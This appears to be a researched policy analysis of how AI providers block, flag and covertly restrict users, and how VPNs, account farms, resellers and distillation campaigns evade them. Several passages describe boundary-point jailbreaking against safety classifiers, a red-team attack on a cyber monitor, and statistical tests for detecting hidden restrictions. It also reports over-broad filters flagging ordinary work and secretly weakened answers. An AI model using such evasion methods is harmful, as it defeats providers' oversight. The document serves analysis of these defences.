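Suppose 1,000 people share an address and each sends an AI provider 10 harmless requests a day. If the provider's filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, it will flag about 50 of their 10,000 requests every day.

Now suppose the provider designed its rule for households and blocks an address for 24 hours after five flags in a day. A family of four that sends 40 requests a day gets one false flag every five days on average, and its chance of getting five or more in a day is about one in 560,000. The address shared by 1,000 users reaches five flags in about 2.4 hours if requests arrive evenly. After each block ends, it takes another 2.4 hours to trigger the next, so the users are locked out about 91% of the time. If the provider makes each repeat block longer, as it might for a repeat offender, the lockout soon becomes permanent.

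The provider could raise the limit for this address to 80 flags a day. Harmless requests alone would then trigger a block about once in 50 years. But suppose an abuser joins the network and sends 100 requests a day, and the filter flags 20% of them. On a home connection, this person would break the five-flag rule almost every day. On the shared address, the daily total rises only from about 50 flags to about 70, and it stays below the limit on seven days out of eight.

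A limit of 65 would catch the abuser on about three days in four. It would also block the address on about nine days a year when there was no abuser, and every successful block would shut out 1,000 innocent people. Real results would probably be worse, because false flags tend to come in bursts.

The abuser is easy to find if the provider counts flags by account instead of by address, because 20 of the abuser's 100 requests are flagged, compared with one in 200 for everyone else.

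### How often websites limit shared addresses

To measure the problem, Giotsas and Fayed first had to find out which addresses were shared. They ran traceroutes, network tests that list the machines traffic passes through, from over 9,000 small measuring devices on people's connections. Internet engineers have reserved a range of addresses for carrier-grade NAT, so an address from that range between a home router and the public internet is strong evidence that the connection uses it. The researchers also searched the names that network operators give their addresses for terms such as "cgnat", and collected VPN addresses partly by subscribing to VPN services.

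This gave them over 200,000 addresses behind carrier-grade NAT, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and almost 900,000 that each served a single customer. They trained a classifier to tell the three groups apart, mainly by the variety of the traffic. A machine that scans websites may send a huge number of requests, but they look alike, whereas a thousand phone users have different browsers and visit unrelated sites. The classifier put 98% of the test addresses in the right group. Most of its errors were mistaking VPNs and proxies for carrier-grade NAT.

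Websites that use Cloudflare rate-limited carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often as other addresses. Yet bots sent an average of only 7% of requests from the shared addresses, compared with 13.1% from the others. The medians were almost the same (4.8% and 4.7%). The averages differed because some unshared addresses sent little except bot traffic.

The extra limits are probably due to the volume of requests. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a set of slides by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues on the same research, reports that carrier-grade NAT addresses generated 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. If a website allows each address 100 requests a minute, an address shared by many people will reach that limit much sooner than one used by a single family.

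The threefold difference is between addresses, not people, so it doesn't show that someone behind carrier-grade NAT is three times as likely to be limited. Cloudflare's customers set the rules behind those limits, and Cloudflare found that its own bot detection did not treat shared addresses more harshly.

Cloudflare can block OpenAI's users too. OpenAI's *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?* lists VPN use and a connection from a "high-risk area" as possible causes. It suggests turning off the VPN, connecting from a lower-risk location or waiting. A phone user in such an area who isn't using a VPN can only wait or look for another network.

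### Shared addresses on public blocklists

A provider can also end up blocking shared addresses by relying on someone else's list of bad addresses. Ramanathan and colleagues searched 151 public blocklists for addresses that several people were using at once. They used a crawler to message different ports at the same address on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and counted the address as shared if two users with different IDs replied.

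About 30,000 of the 2.2 million listed addresses (1.4%) met this test, and 60% of the lists contained at least one. The crawler detected only two users behind most of these addresses, and 78 behind the busiest. These figures are lower limits because the method misses anyone who isn't using BitTorrent at the time. An address with two detected users could belong to two housemates or to a mobile network with thousands of customers.

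The researchers also surveyed 65 network operators, of whom 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Only 34 answered the questions about shared addresses, and 56% of those believed that carrier-grade NAT made the lists less accurate. Many operators therefore seem to know about the errors, but may prefer a list with some innocent users on it to no list.

### What Facebook's data shows about address blocks

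Neither study could count actual users, because websites and blocklists usually have data only on traffic. Facebook, however, knows which accounts use an address. *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior* (Li and Freeman, 2020) used samples of Facebook's records to compare ordinary accounts with millions that the company had identified as abusive.

On one day in April 2020, only a third of IPv4 addresses had just one user, compared with 95% of IPv6 addresses. The busiest IPv4 address in the sample had 830,000 users in a week. Abusive accounts were especially likely to share an address with other users. Of the IPv4 addresses with at least one abusive account, 73% had more than 10 ordinary users on the same day, and only 3.4% had none. On IPv6, 63% of the addresses with an abusive account had no ordinary users.

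Li and Freeman then simulated a simple policy in which Facebook would act on every address where the share of abusive accounts had exceeded a threshold the day before. They worked out whom this would have affected, and repeated the simulation for IPv6 ranges known as /64s. Each /64 contains all the addresses that share the same first 64 bits, and often corresponds to a home or office network.

| What Facebook acts on | Abusive share on the previous day | Abusive accounts affected | Ordinary accounts affected |
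|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 address | Above zero | 65.8% | 27.1% |
| IPv4 address | Above 10% | 9.7% | 0.16% |
| IPv6 address | Above zero | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| IPv6 address | Above 10% | 13.0% | 0.01% |
| IPv6 /64 range | Above zero | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| IPv6 /64 range | Above 10% | 19.8% | 0.2% |

Acting on every IPv4 address with an abusive account would have affected more than a quarter of ordinary users. The 10% threshold avoids nearly all of that harm but misses nine in ten abusive accounts. At the same threshold, acting on IPv6 /64 ranges catches about twice as many abusive accounts with a similar error rate.

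The threshold works well for single IPv6 addresses because heavily shared IPv6 addresses are rare and easy to recognise. AT&T Mobility, an American network, had 96% of the IPv6 addresses with more than 10,000 users, and those addresses followed a distinctive pattern. A service could handle them separately and be stricter with the rest. On IPv4, the heavily shared addresses were spread over 1,568 networks, with the largest share at Telkom Indonesia.

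An AI provider shouldn't expect the same percentages. If it has fewer abusers than Facebook, fewer of its ordinary users will share an address with one. Facebook also caught most abusive accounts within a day, so abusers had to keep starting again, often from a new address. A policy based on the previous day's addresses might therefore work better on a service that reacts more slowly.

IPv6 can't help users whose networks don't offer it. In Li and Freeman's data, over a quarter of networks had fewer than 10% of their users on IPv6. If a provider is lenient with IPv6 users but keeps its old rules for IPv4, its mistakes will continue to harm people on those networks.

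### How one laptop cost MIT its access to JSTOR

The best-documented case of a university losing a service because of one user predates today's chatbots and involves JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. In 2010, any computer on the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could access JSTOR, including visitors' computers. MIT's *Report to the President*, a review completed in July 2013, describes the case in detail.

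On the evening of 25 September, a laptop at MIT began to download articles automatically. It requested over 450,000 in 11 hours and overloaded a JSTOR server. JSTOR blocked the laptop's IP address, but the downloads continued from the next address in sequence. The following day JSTOR blocked the whole range of 256 addresses. MIT found that the laptop belonged to a guest and cancelled its network registration, and JSTOR lifted the block.

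The laptop came back on 9 October, after its owner had slightly changed the hardware address that MIT's network used to identify it. It deleted its JSTOR cookie after every download, so JSTOR's engineers thought they were dealing with thousands of machines. Several servers failed. This time JSTOR blocked all of MIT's roughly 16.8 million addresses after only about 8,000 downloads, but the entire campus lost access for three days.

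In late November the downloads resumed, slowly enough that JSTOR didn't notice for about a month. On 26 December it blocked the same range of 256 addresses as in September, except for the one address it had seen the laptop use. It answered requests from that address with strings of zeros and meaningless articles. But the laptop also had an address in the neighbouring range, and kept downloading real articles through it. By early January there had been over 4.3 million downloads since November.

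On 4 January 2011, an MIT engineer found the laptop under a cardboard box in a basement wiring closet. Two days later, police arrested its owner, the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz. Federal prosecutors charged him, and he died by suicide in 2013 while the case was pending.

JSTOR widened its blocks from one address to millions, but Swartz needed only one unblocked address. The wider blocks mostly affected people who had nothing to do with him. MIT and JSTOR chose individual login as the remedy. From 10 January 2011, a system designed by MIT's libraries checked that anyone who opened JSTOR over the campus network was a student or member of staff, and guests had to use a computer in the library. MIT could have introduced the system in October, but JSTOR wanted time to add a message explaining the change to users.

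At first, JSTOR had little information to identify an individual user, because it recognised its university customers by their networks. An AI provider that requires a login can act against one account from the start. It faces a similar problem only when it serves people who haven't logged in, or when the person it wants to stop keeps opening new accounts.

### Reports from campuses and classrooms

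There is no well-documented case of an AI company blocking a whole university or mobile carrier because of one user's misuse. The closest case involved traffic volume. Moran reported in *Final exam crunch crashes ChatGPT*, published in Tulane University's student newspaper, The Tulane Hullabaloo, on 2 May 2023, that ChatGPT had stopped working for some students on the university's Wi-Fi just before final exams. Tulane's vice president for information technology said that ChatGPT limited traffic by network and that his staff had seen it do so.

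One student regained access by switching to his phone's mobile connection, which fits that explanation. But the explanation came from Tulane, not OpenAI. Nobody suggested that the students had broken any rules.

Other reports offer weaker evidence. In *Need help with you allowing access to my Artificial Intelligence class students*, a forum post on the AI model hosting site Hugging Face, a college teacher wrote that only about half the class could log in. The teacher suspected that the site had mistaken the class for an attack because all the students shared one address. CFRL Radio reported that students at Fanshawe College in Canada had trouble reaching ChatGPT and Gemini over the Wi-Fi in their residences. The college said it didn't block such tools, and an outside analyst suggested that the network's security settings might be responsible.

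The lack of good cases doesn't show that such blocks are rare. A blocked user sees an error message and can't tell whether the block came from the AI company, a security contractor like Cloudflare or the local network, and even a university's technical staff may have to guess.

### Remedies and what they cost

A provider can start by detecting shared addresses and allowing more requests from them. Cloudflare's *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) describes an early version, which estimated how many people shared an address from the number of different ports and browsers. Cloudflare planned to raise the limits for shared addresses cautiously, so that abusers there would still face some limit. Higher limits make an address more attractive to abusers. Browsers also report their own name and version, so one abuser can pass for many users by sending false ones. A newer classifier uses signals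 that are harder to fake, such as the timing of connections, but its most common error is to give some VPNs and proxies the lenient treatment meant for phone customers.

The provider could also judge an address by its flags per user, or per request, instead of the total. This treats the family and the 1,000 strangers equally. But the abuser in the earlier example raises the shared address's flag rate only from 0.5% to about 0.7%, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily variation. The provider therefore loses much of its ability to notice one abuser among many users.

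If the provider finds an address suspicious, it can show visitors a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, instead of blocking them. When 1,000 people each spend 10 seconds on one, they lose almost three hours in total, which is far better than losing the service for a day. However, a patient abuser can also pass the test, and some people with disabilities may not be able to.

Habib and colleagues favour wider use of systems like Privacy Pass, which reduces how often people have to take such tests. A browser that passes once receives a set of tokens and can use one each time a website would otherwise challenge it. The token shows that the browser passed a test without identifying the browser. This protects privacy but prevents the website from using the token to recognise a returning abuser. Adding a stable identifier for each user would solve this problem but give up some of the privacy.

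An AI company can also ask the network's operator for help, since the operator can often identify the person behind a connection. MIT's libraries dealt with 65 cases of excessive use in the 2010–11 academic year, and a warning email was almost always enough. That didn't work on Swartz because he had registered with a disposable email address. The operator may also be unavailable. When JSTOR wrote to MIT on 26 December, the library staff were on leave and didn't see the message for eight days. A mobile carrier with millions of customers may have no reason to investigate, and its customers may not want it to tell an AI company who they are.

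For most purposes, the best remedy is to rely on the account and treat the address as a minor clue. The provider can then no longer serve people anonymously, as MIT's guests discovered. It still needs address limits to stop floods of logged-out traffic and to slow bulk account creation.

Those limits can block a class of beginners. In *When i let my students make an account in ChatGpt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a teacher of adult courses reported a temporary block whenever the students signed up together. Another user called the block spam prevention and suggested that the students create their accounts at home. This would spread the sign-ups over many addresses, but an account farm can do the same with residential proxies.

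## Changing a flagged user's prompts or model without saying so

A user who is blocked at least knows it. JSTOR tried something different when it accepted requests from the laptop at MIT but sent back meaningless articles. An AI provider can do this much less conspicuously, because nobody knows in advance what a model's answer to a new question should look like. Changing a user's prompt, model or answer without telling the user is a silent intervention.

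### How a provider can change an answer

The simplest method is to add text to the prompt. When Anthropic's software detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, it can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation. A provider could also rewrite the user's words, for example by turning a request for a working exploit into one for a general explanation.

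Providers can also add text to the user's own message. *System Prompts*, Anthropic's page of standing instructions for its chat apps, lists six "reminders" that Claude Opus 4.7 might receive as of April 2026, including an ethics reminder and a cyber warning. Anthropic adds at least one of them, for long conversations, to the end of the user's message. A user could forge such a reminder, so Anthropic tells Claude that the company never sends one that loosens Claude's restrictions. The public page discloses that the reminders exist, but not whether Anthropic attached one to a particular message.

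A provider can also leave the prompt alone and interfere with the model's calculations. A model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it chooses each word. With a steering vector, the provider changes the activations *h* at some layer to

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *v* is a direction associated with some behaviour and *α* sets the strength of the push. One common way to find *v* is to record the average activations when a model gives expert answers and when it gives beginner-level ones, and subtract one from the other. If *α* is too small, nothing much happens, and if it is too large, the model may start to write nonsense.

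Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) changes the model itself, but only slightly. The provider trains a small set of extra numbers and adds them to the model's existing ones. In one popular version, the correction to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers is built from two tables of 4,096 by 8, which together contain about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the main model and apply the correction only to flagged requests.

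Swapping in a weaker model takes less engineering, because the provider usually runs several models already. The provider can also have software cut or rewrite parts of the finished answer.

### The request or the record

A provider can apply any of these methods because of what a request contains or because of the user's record. Suppose a programmer asks for help with a memory bug, a filter mistakes the question for an attack, and a weaker model answers it. If the programmer then asks for a soup recipe and the strongest model answers, the content of the first request triggered the switch. If the weaker model answers the recipe question too, the provider is acting on the programmer's record. Only a restriction based on the record counts as persistent enforcement, because it follows the user from one request to the next.

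Users often confuse flags on individual requests with restrictions on their account because the two can feel the same. Someone who works on security software all day, for example, may have every request flagged for its content alone.

Published descriptions don't always distinguish between the triggers either. In its instructions to Claude, Anthropic attributes the reminders to a classifier or "some other condition". The other condition could be a user's record, but the only one Anthropic describes is a long conversation. The enhanced safety filters for users who repeatedly break Anthropic's rules do depend on the user's record, but Anthropic describes them as more sensitive detection, not as text added to prompts.

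### Claude Fable 5

The best-known plan for silent intervention was triggered by the content of the request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with extra safeguards for general use. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it and the user would see a notice.

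Anthropic treated a fourth category, requests aimed at developing frontier language models (the most advanced ones), differently. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the model's release, quotes the original passage from its system card. Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on these requests without telling the user. Its examples were pipelines for a model's initial training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic could modify prompts or use steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). It would not switch the user to another model, and Claude would still try to help.

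Anthropic said it restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards. It also said that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical restriction would affect companies willing to ignore those terms.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could still affect a large share of an individual customer's requests. If the affected organisations together sent 0.1% of the traffic, Anthropic would be weakening the answers to about 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they were heavier users than average.

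The described trigger was what a request asked for, so this concentration doesn't mean that Anthropic had put those organisations on a list. A company with no previous flags could get a weakened answer to its first question about chip design and a normal answer to its next question about payroll. The Fable 5 measure was therefore not persistent enforcement, although a provider could use the same methods on every request from a flagged account.

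The launch announcement listed the three visible categories, but the hidden one appeared only in the 319-page system card. Researchers found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected some of the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same kind of research while hindering others.

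Some of these complaints were about the restriction and some were about the secrecy. Howard's objection would apply equally to an open refusal. Lambert objected to losing access without notice, and a visible switch to another model would fix the lack of notice but not the loss of access.

Critics also spoke of "sabotage", which goes further than Anthropic's description. The company wrote that it would make Claude less effective, not that it would plant errors, but a user who received a bad answer would have had trouble telling the difference. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), early prototypes of the methods caused repeated reasoning failures as a side effect, although the company reports that the version it launched did not increase signs of distress in the model.

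### Anthropic's reversal

Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other three categories. Flagged API requests would get a refusal with a reason, and developers could choose to have another model answer instead. The company still restricted the same kind of work.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for choosing an invisible safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, and Anthropic chose it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised.

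The reasoning behind the trade-off is sound as far as it goes. Someone who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice disappears, so a visible filter also has to catch the rewordings, and harmless requests that resemble them. Someone who sees no notice has less reason to reword anything. But the number of mistakes is only part of the cost. Suppose the two filters performed as follows on a million requests:

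| | Narrow, silent filter | Broad, visible filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 300 | 3,000 |
| Harmless requests among them | 30 | 2,700 |
| Time lost per mistake | 4 hours | 1 minute |
| Total time lost | 120 hours | 45 hours |

The visible filter makes 90 times as many mistakes but wastes less time, because its notice lets people go elsewhere. Without a notice, a person may spend an afternoon debugging bad code. This result depends on the assumed times. If each user loses ten minutes to the weaker model's answer instead of one, the visible filter wastes 450 hours and the silent one wastes less. Anthropic published no error rates with its explanation, so outsiders can't repeat this calculation with real numbers.

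The visible filters made mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. The example shows how quickly a company can learn of a mistake that its users can see. It isn't evidence that the reversal caused more false flags, because the mistake probably came from the biology filter, which had been visible from the start.

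A commenter on the essay about silent safeguards says they were using Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine learning paper when the system switched to Opus 4.8. The answers were good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute four months earlier, which also involved users' records. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI would send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and count "strikes" against each account. Users who often did high-risk security work would have to verify their identity to keep the model's advanced capabilities. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), an announcement from the same day, warned that the safeguards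 might affect developers and security professionals but didn't mention the switch to another model.

A week later, a subscriber noticed that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced an answer, although they had selected GPT-5.3-Codex. They posted the log entry on Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A later commenter reported that the switching had returned even though they had completed the identity check.

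Users could find the switch in the log only because OpenAI's servers reported the real model. OpenAI could have had the servers return the name of the model the user had selected, so it seems fairer to call the switch unannounced than concealed, though the difference matters little in practice to someone who never opens the logs.

*Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a statement that the company planned to add notices throughout Codex with a link to the identity check. These notices were in place by the end of April. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for programmers that draws on OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI sent a single suspicious request to GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, it sent every request from the account to that model until the user qualified for trusted access or the restriction ended.

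Vaughan suggests that users who suspect a restriction send Codex a trivial command, such as one that prints the word "test", and look up which model answered. If it was GPT-5.2, the cause is probably the account's record, since the content of such a simple request can hardly be the reason.

Some of the flags were plainly wrong. In April one user reported being flagged while reorganising the interface of their own program, with no security-related prompts. Another was flagged while preparing an entry for a machine learning competition. OpenAI staff thanked the first user and said the report would help them tune the classifier. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by August users were still complaining that ordinary programming terms such as "token" and "secrets" set off the classifier and that a flag carried over into unrelated sessions. Some believed that a single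 flag was enough to affect later sessions. They may have been right, or they may not have noticed earlier flags.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that such mistakes were common in borderline cases. The company tested its monitor on difficult examples that security experts had labelled:

| What the monitor judged | Share of dangerous examples it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
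| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

For every 100 dangerous prompts in the test, the monitor flagged 78, along with about 132 prompts that weren't dangerous. OpenAI had tuned it to catch as many dangerous prompts as possible at the expense of accuracy. The test consisted of successful attacks on an earlier version and cases on the border between high and low risk, so these rates don't apply to everyday programming. The system card doesn't give the number of users OpenAI switched to the weaker model.

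OpenAI also had alternatives to switching models without notice. It planned to return an error with the code "cyber_policy" to companies that would use the model through the API when suspicious activity passed a threshold. OpenAI later told users that the retry control during GPT-5.6's account-level checks would not silently switch models.

### What secrecy does to an abuser

The main argument for secrecy is that abusers can learn from every visible refusal. The essay on Fable 5 cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method published by the UK's AI Security Institute. Software changes a prompt slightly, checks whether the classifier flags it, keeps the changes that help, and repeats until a prompt gets through. This works because each attempt has a clear result. If the provider returns a slightly worse answer instead of refusing, the software has to judge the quality of every answer, which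 is slower and less reliable.

The institute also tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor set to block dangerous content. In about ten hours, its testers built a general-purpose attack that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. But closing accounts after repeated flags would make it harder to try that many times, and it doesn't require secrecy.

Secrecy also keeps an operator from knowing when to switch accounts. An operator with spare accounts can replace a banned one in minutes. If the provider instead quietly weakens the responses an account receives, the operator may waste days on it, and investigators can use that time to find the operator's other accounts.

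This advantage lasts only until the operator checks. A restriction based on an account's record also affects harmless requests, so an operator can send the same programming tasks through a fresh account and one they suspect is restricted, then compare the results. Suppose the normal model solves 90% of the tasks. The table gives the number of tasks the operator must send through each account to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

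| Tasks the weakened account solves | Tasks needed per account |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 20 |
| 70% | about 60 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 690 |

A restriction is therefore hard to detect only if it leaves the abuser with most of the model's ability. An account farm can run the test automatically every day, so it would rarely lose more than a day's work. Someone with a single account and no reason to be suspicious won't run it.

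Comparing accounts is much less useful when the trigger is the content of the request, as with Fable 5, because both accounts get the same weakened answer. One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to recognise the weakened answers within hours, but another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model at full strength on such work could easily tell. The second commenter has the better argument, at least for difficult research where nobody knows the right answer. On tasks with a known solution, a developer could compare Fable 5 with another company's model or check whether it did unusually badly on one subject.

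### What secrecy does to everyone else

Innocent users can't report a mistake they don't know about. The essay's author credits user complaints with much of the improvement in Anthropic's earlier filters, and worries that a hidden filter could grow broader without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's staff can review a sample of flagged requests without waiting for complaints, but a reviewer who sees one prompt may not know that it belongs to a university course. A provider could delay the notice by a week or two, which would slow down an abuser's experiments and still let an innocent user contest the change.

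Hidden changes can also distort research. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and the version without its safeguards scored 88.0%. Anthropic could explain the gap because it knew that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a safety refusal and been rerouted to Opus 4.8. If the rerouting had been hidden, an outside tester would have attributed the lower score to Fable 5 alone. The provider could exempt recognised testers, but they would then be measuring a model the public can't use, and would need the company's permission to evaluate it.

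Researchers can lose out even if the filter never affects their answers. The essay's author asked friends who work on AI safety whether their projects would trigger the hidden restriction. Hardly any could tell, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Anthropic had disclosed that some answers would be worse but not which ones, so anyone who worked near the restricted subject had reason to distrust a disappointing answer.

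The most serious danger is that someone will rely on a weakened answer. Suppose a hospital's engineer asks a model to look for security flaws in the patient login page. If the model refuses, the engineer will use another tool, but if it has been silently weakened and finds nothing, the engineer may conclude that the page is safe. This danger may be one reason Anthropic used visible notices for cybersecurity and biology. That choice puzzled the essay's author because misuse in those fields could do more harm.

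A provider can avoid some of this danger by choosing a different method. If it adds an instruction to be careful with malware, Claude may openly decline part of a task, and the user then knows what is missing. Reducing the model's general ability gives the user no such warning. Swapping in a weaker model falls somewhere in between, because GPT-5.2 was still a competent programmer but might miss flaws that the selected model would have found.

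A provider should also want more evidence before it restricts a user secretly. In the earlier example, a 1% probability of abuse justified a mild check. If a hidden restriction does an innocent person 100 times as much harm as that check because nobody notices it, the threshold rises to 50%. Only 37.1% of the prompts that OpenAI's monitor flagged in its difficult test were dangerous, so flags of that quality could justify a visible delay but not a hidden restriction. Secrecy is easier to justify when investigators have confirmed that an account belongs to an attacker and want a few days to trace the rest of the operation.

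## How VPNs, account farms and resellers defeat enforcement

An abuser who loses an account can buy the parts of a new identity from other people. Okta attributes the demand to the cost of AI models and to access restrictions, since American companies don't offer their best models in China. Many buyers probably just want a cheaper coding assistant. But the same sellers serve people whom a provider has banned for misuse, and their products make unreliable nearly every signal the provider could use to recognise those people.

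### What the sellers supply

VPNs and residential proxies both give users other IP addresses, but residential proxies also make it harder to tell that someone is hiding, because the traffic comes through home connections. A proxy operator may pay app makers to include relay software or may use infected devices, so householders often don't know that strangers are using their connection. An AI provider that counts flags by address sees a few requests from each of thousands of homes. Okta says blocking these addresses is risky because they belong to ordinary consumers and often have little or no history of abuse.

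Account farms supply email addresses, phone numbers and payment details that no banned user has used, so the provider cannot use them to link a new account to a banned one. According to Okta, fraudsters also let fake accounts age so that they look legitimate. An aged account also escapes the limits that a provider places on new ones. Okta's publications disagree about how fast these farms work. Its technical report spreads the 105,000 sign-up attempts at the AI video service over three years, or about 93 a day. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), Okta's summary of the research, puts them in a single month, or about 3,500 a day.

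Thieves supply accounts that already have a good reputation. Malicious software on a victim's computer copies session tokens and API keys, and a stolen session token lets the thief skip the password and any second login step. In August 2026 Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The data contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for major technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys. The account's real owner gets the bill, and Kirk mentions one of $25,000 and another of nearly $1 million.

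A reseller combines all of these methods. It gathers many accounts into a pool and forwards each customer prompt through one of them. This causes merge errors because each account carries many people's requests, and split errors because each person's requests go through many accounts. A reputation score for such an account averages the behavior of unrelated customers. If the provider closes the account, the reseller moves the traffic to another one, and the customer responsible for the misuse may not notice.

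Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Such networks also spread their traffic across other companies' cloud platforms that offer Claude, so a ban by Anthropic alone may leave part of the network working.

### How resellers undercut the official price

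Resellers often charge 70% to 90% less than the provider, partly because somebody else pays. One reseller that Okta studied pooled cloud accounts that came with $100 of free credit from Amazon, and charged its customers 5% to 15% of the official price per unit of text. An exposed status page showed 881 users, 872 of them active.

If a reseller uses up the full $100 of credit on an account and charges 10% of the official price, it earns $10, so it profits only if the account cost less than that. If the cloud company closes the account after $30 of use, the reseller earns $3. Closing accounts faster and offering less free credit therefore both reduce the reseller's earnings, and neither requires the provider to identify the reseller's customers.

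Resellers have other sources of income, though. They can read every prompt and answer they forward, and some save the exchanges and sell them to AI companies as training data. They can also charge for a leading model and deliver a cheaper one. A reseller that does either could stay in business even if its accounts lose money.

The trade in saved conversations also weakens enforcement, because a company can buy transcripts without having an account that could be banned. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on transcripts of conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, allegedly went further and used a shell company to set up its own reselling service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

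### The distillation campaigns

In February and September 2026, Anthropic published figures on distillation by Chinese companies. An exchange is one prompt and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
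| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The total rose from over 16 million exchanges to about 190 million. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the February report didn't give dates for each campaign, so we can't tell from the table how fast the practice grew. But naming the companies and closing their accounts didn't keep them out. All three companies from the February report appear again in September, and DeepSeek's count is about 80 times as high.

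In February, Anthropic traced these campaigns partly through the linking methods described earlier. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical patterns at coordinated times. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to connect, but data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

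Alibaba's operation was the largest Anthropic has measured. A fixed instruction in every prompt made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account, which is conspicuous for a single customer. But Alibaba had a second pool ready when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts.

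Anthropic had already described part of this campaign in a June letter to American senators, reporting nearly 29 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) places this activity between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two totals shouldn't be added.

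Moonshot's case differed because real people wrote the prompts. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought Moonshot's Kimi model had answered them. Forwarded prompts like these are hard to detect because they come from ordinary use. The prompts also contained secrets, including working passwords and internal code from several large Chinese companies, and the users did not know they were sending them to an American company.

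In a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee, OpenAI reported similar behaviour by accounts linked to DeepSeek employees, which it said had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from.

### How far the accusations can be trusted

Anthropic made these attributions itself. It expresses high confidence in them and says that in some cases other companies saw the same operators on their platforms, but outsiders can't examine the account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. But it can see the traffic directly, and its admission that banned customers kept coming back reflects poorly on its own defences.

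The companies have said little. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) relays that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek didn't answer an inquiry sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not replied to a Chinese state newspaper by the time the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime (which later appeared in Anthropic's September report), calling the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors.

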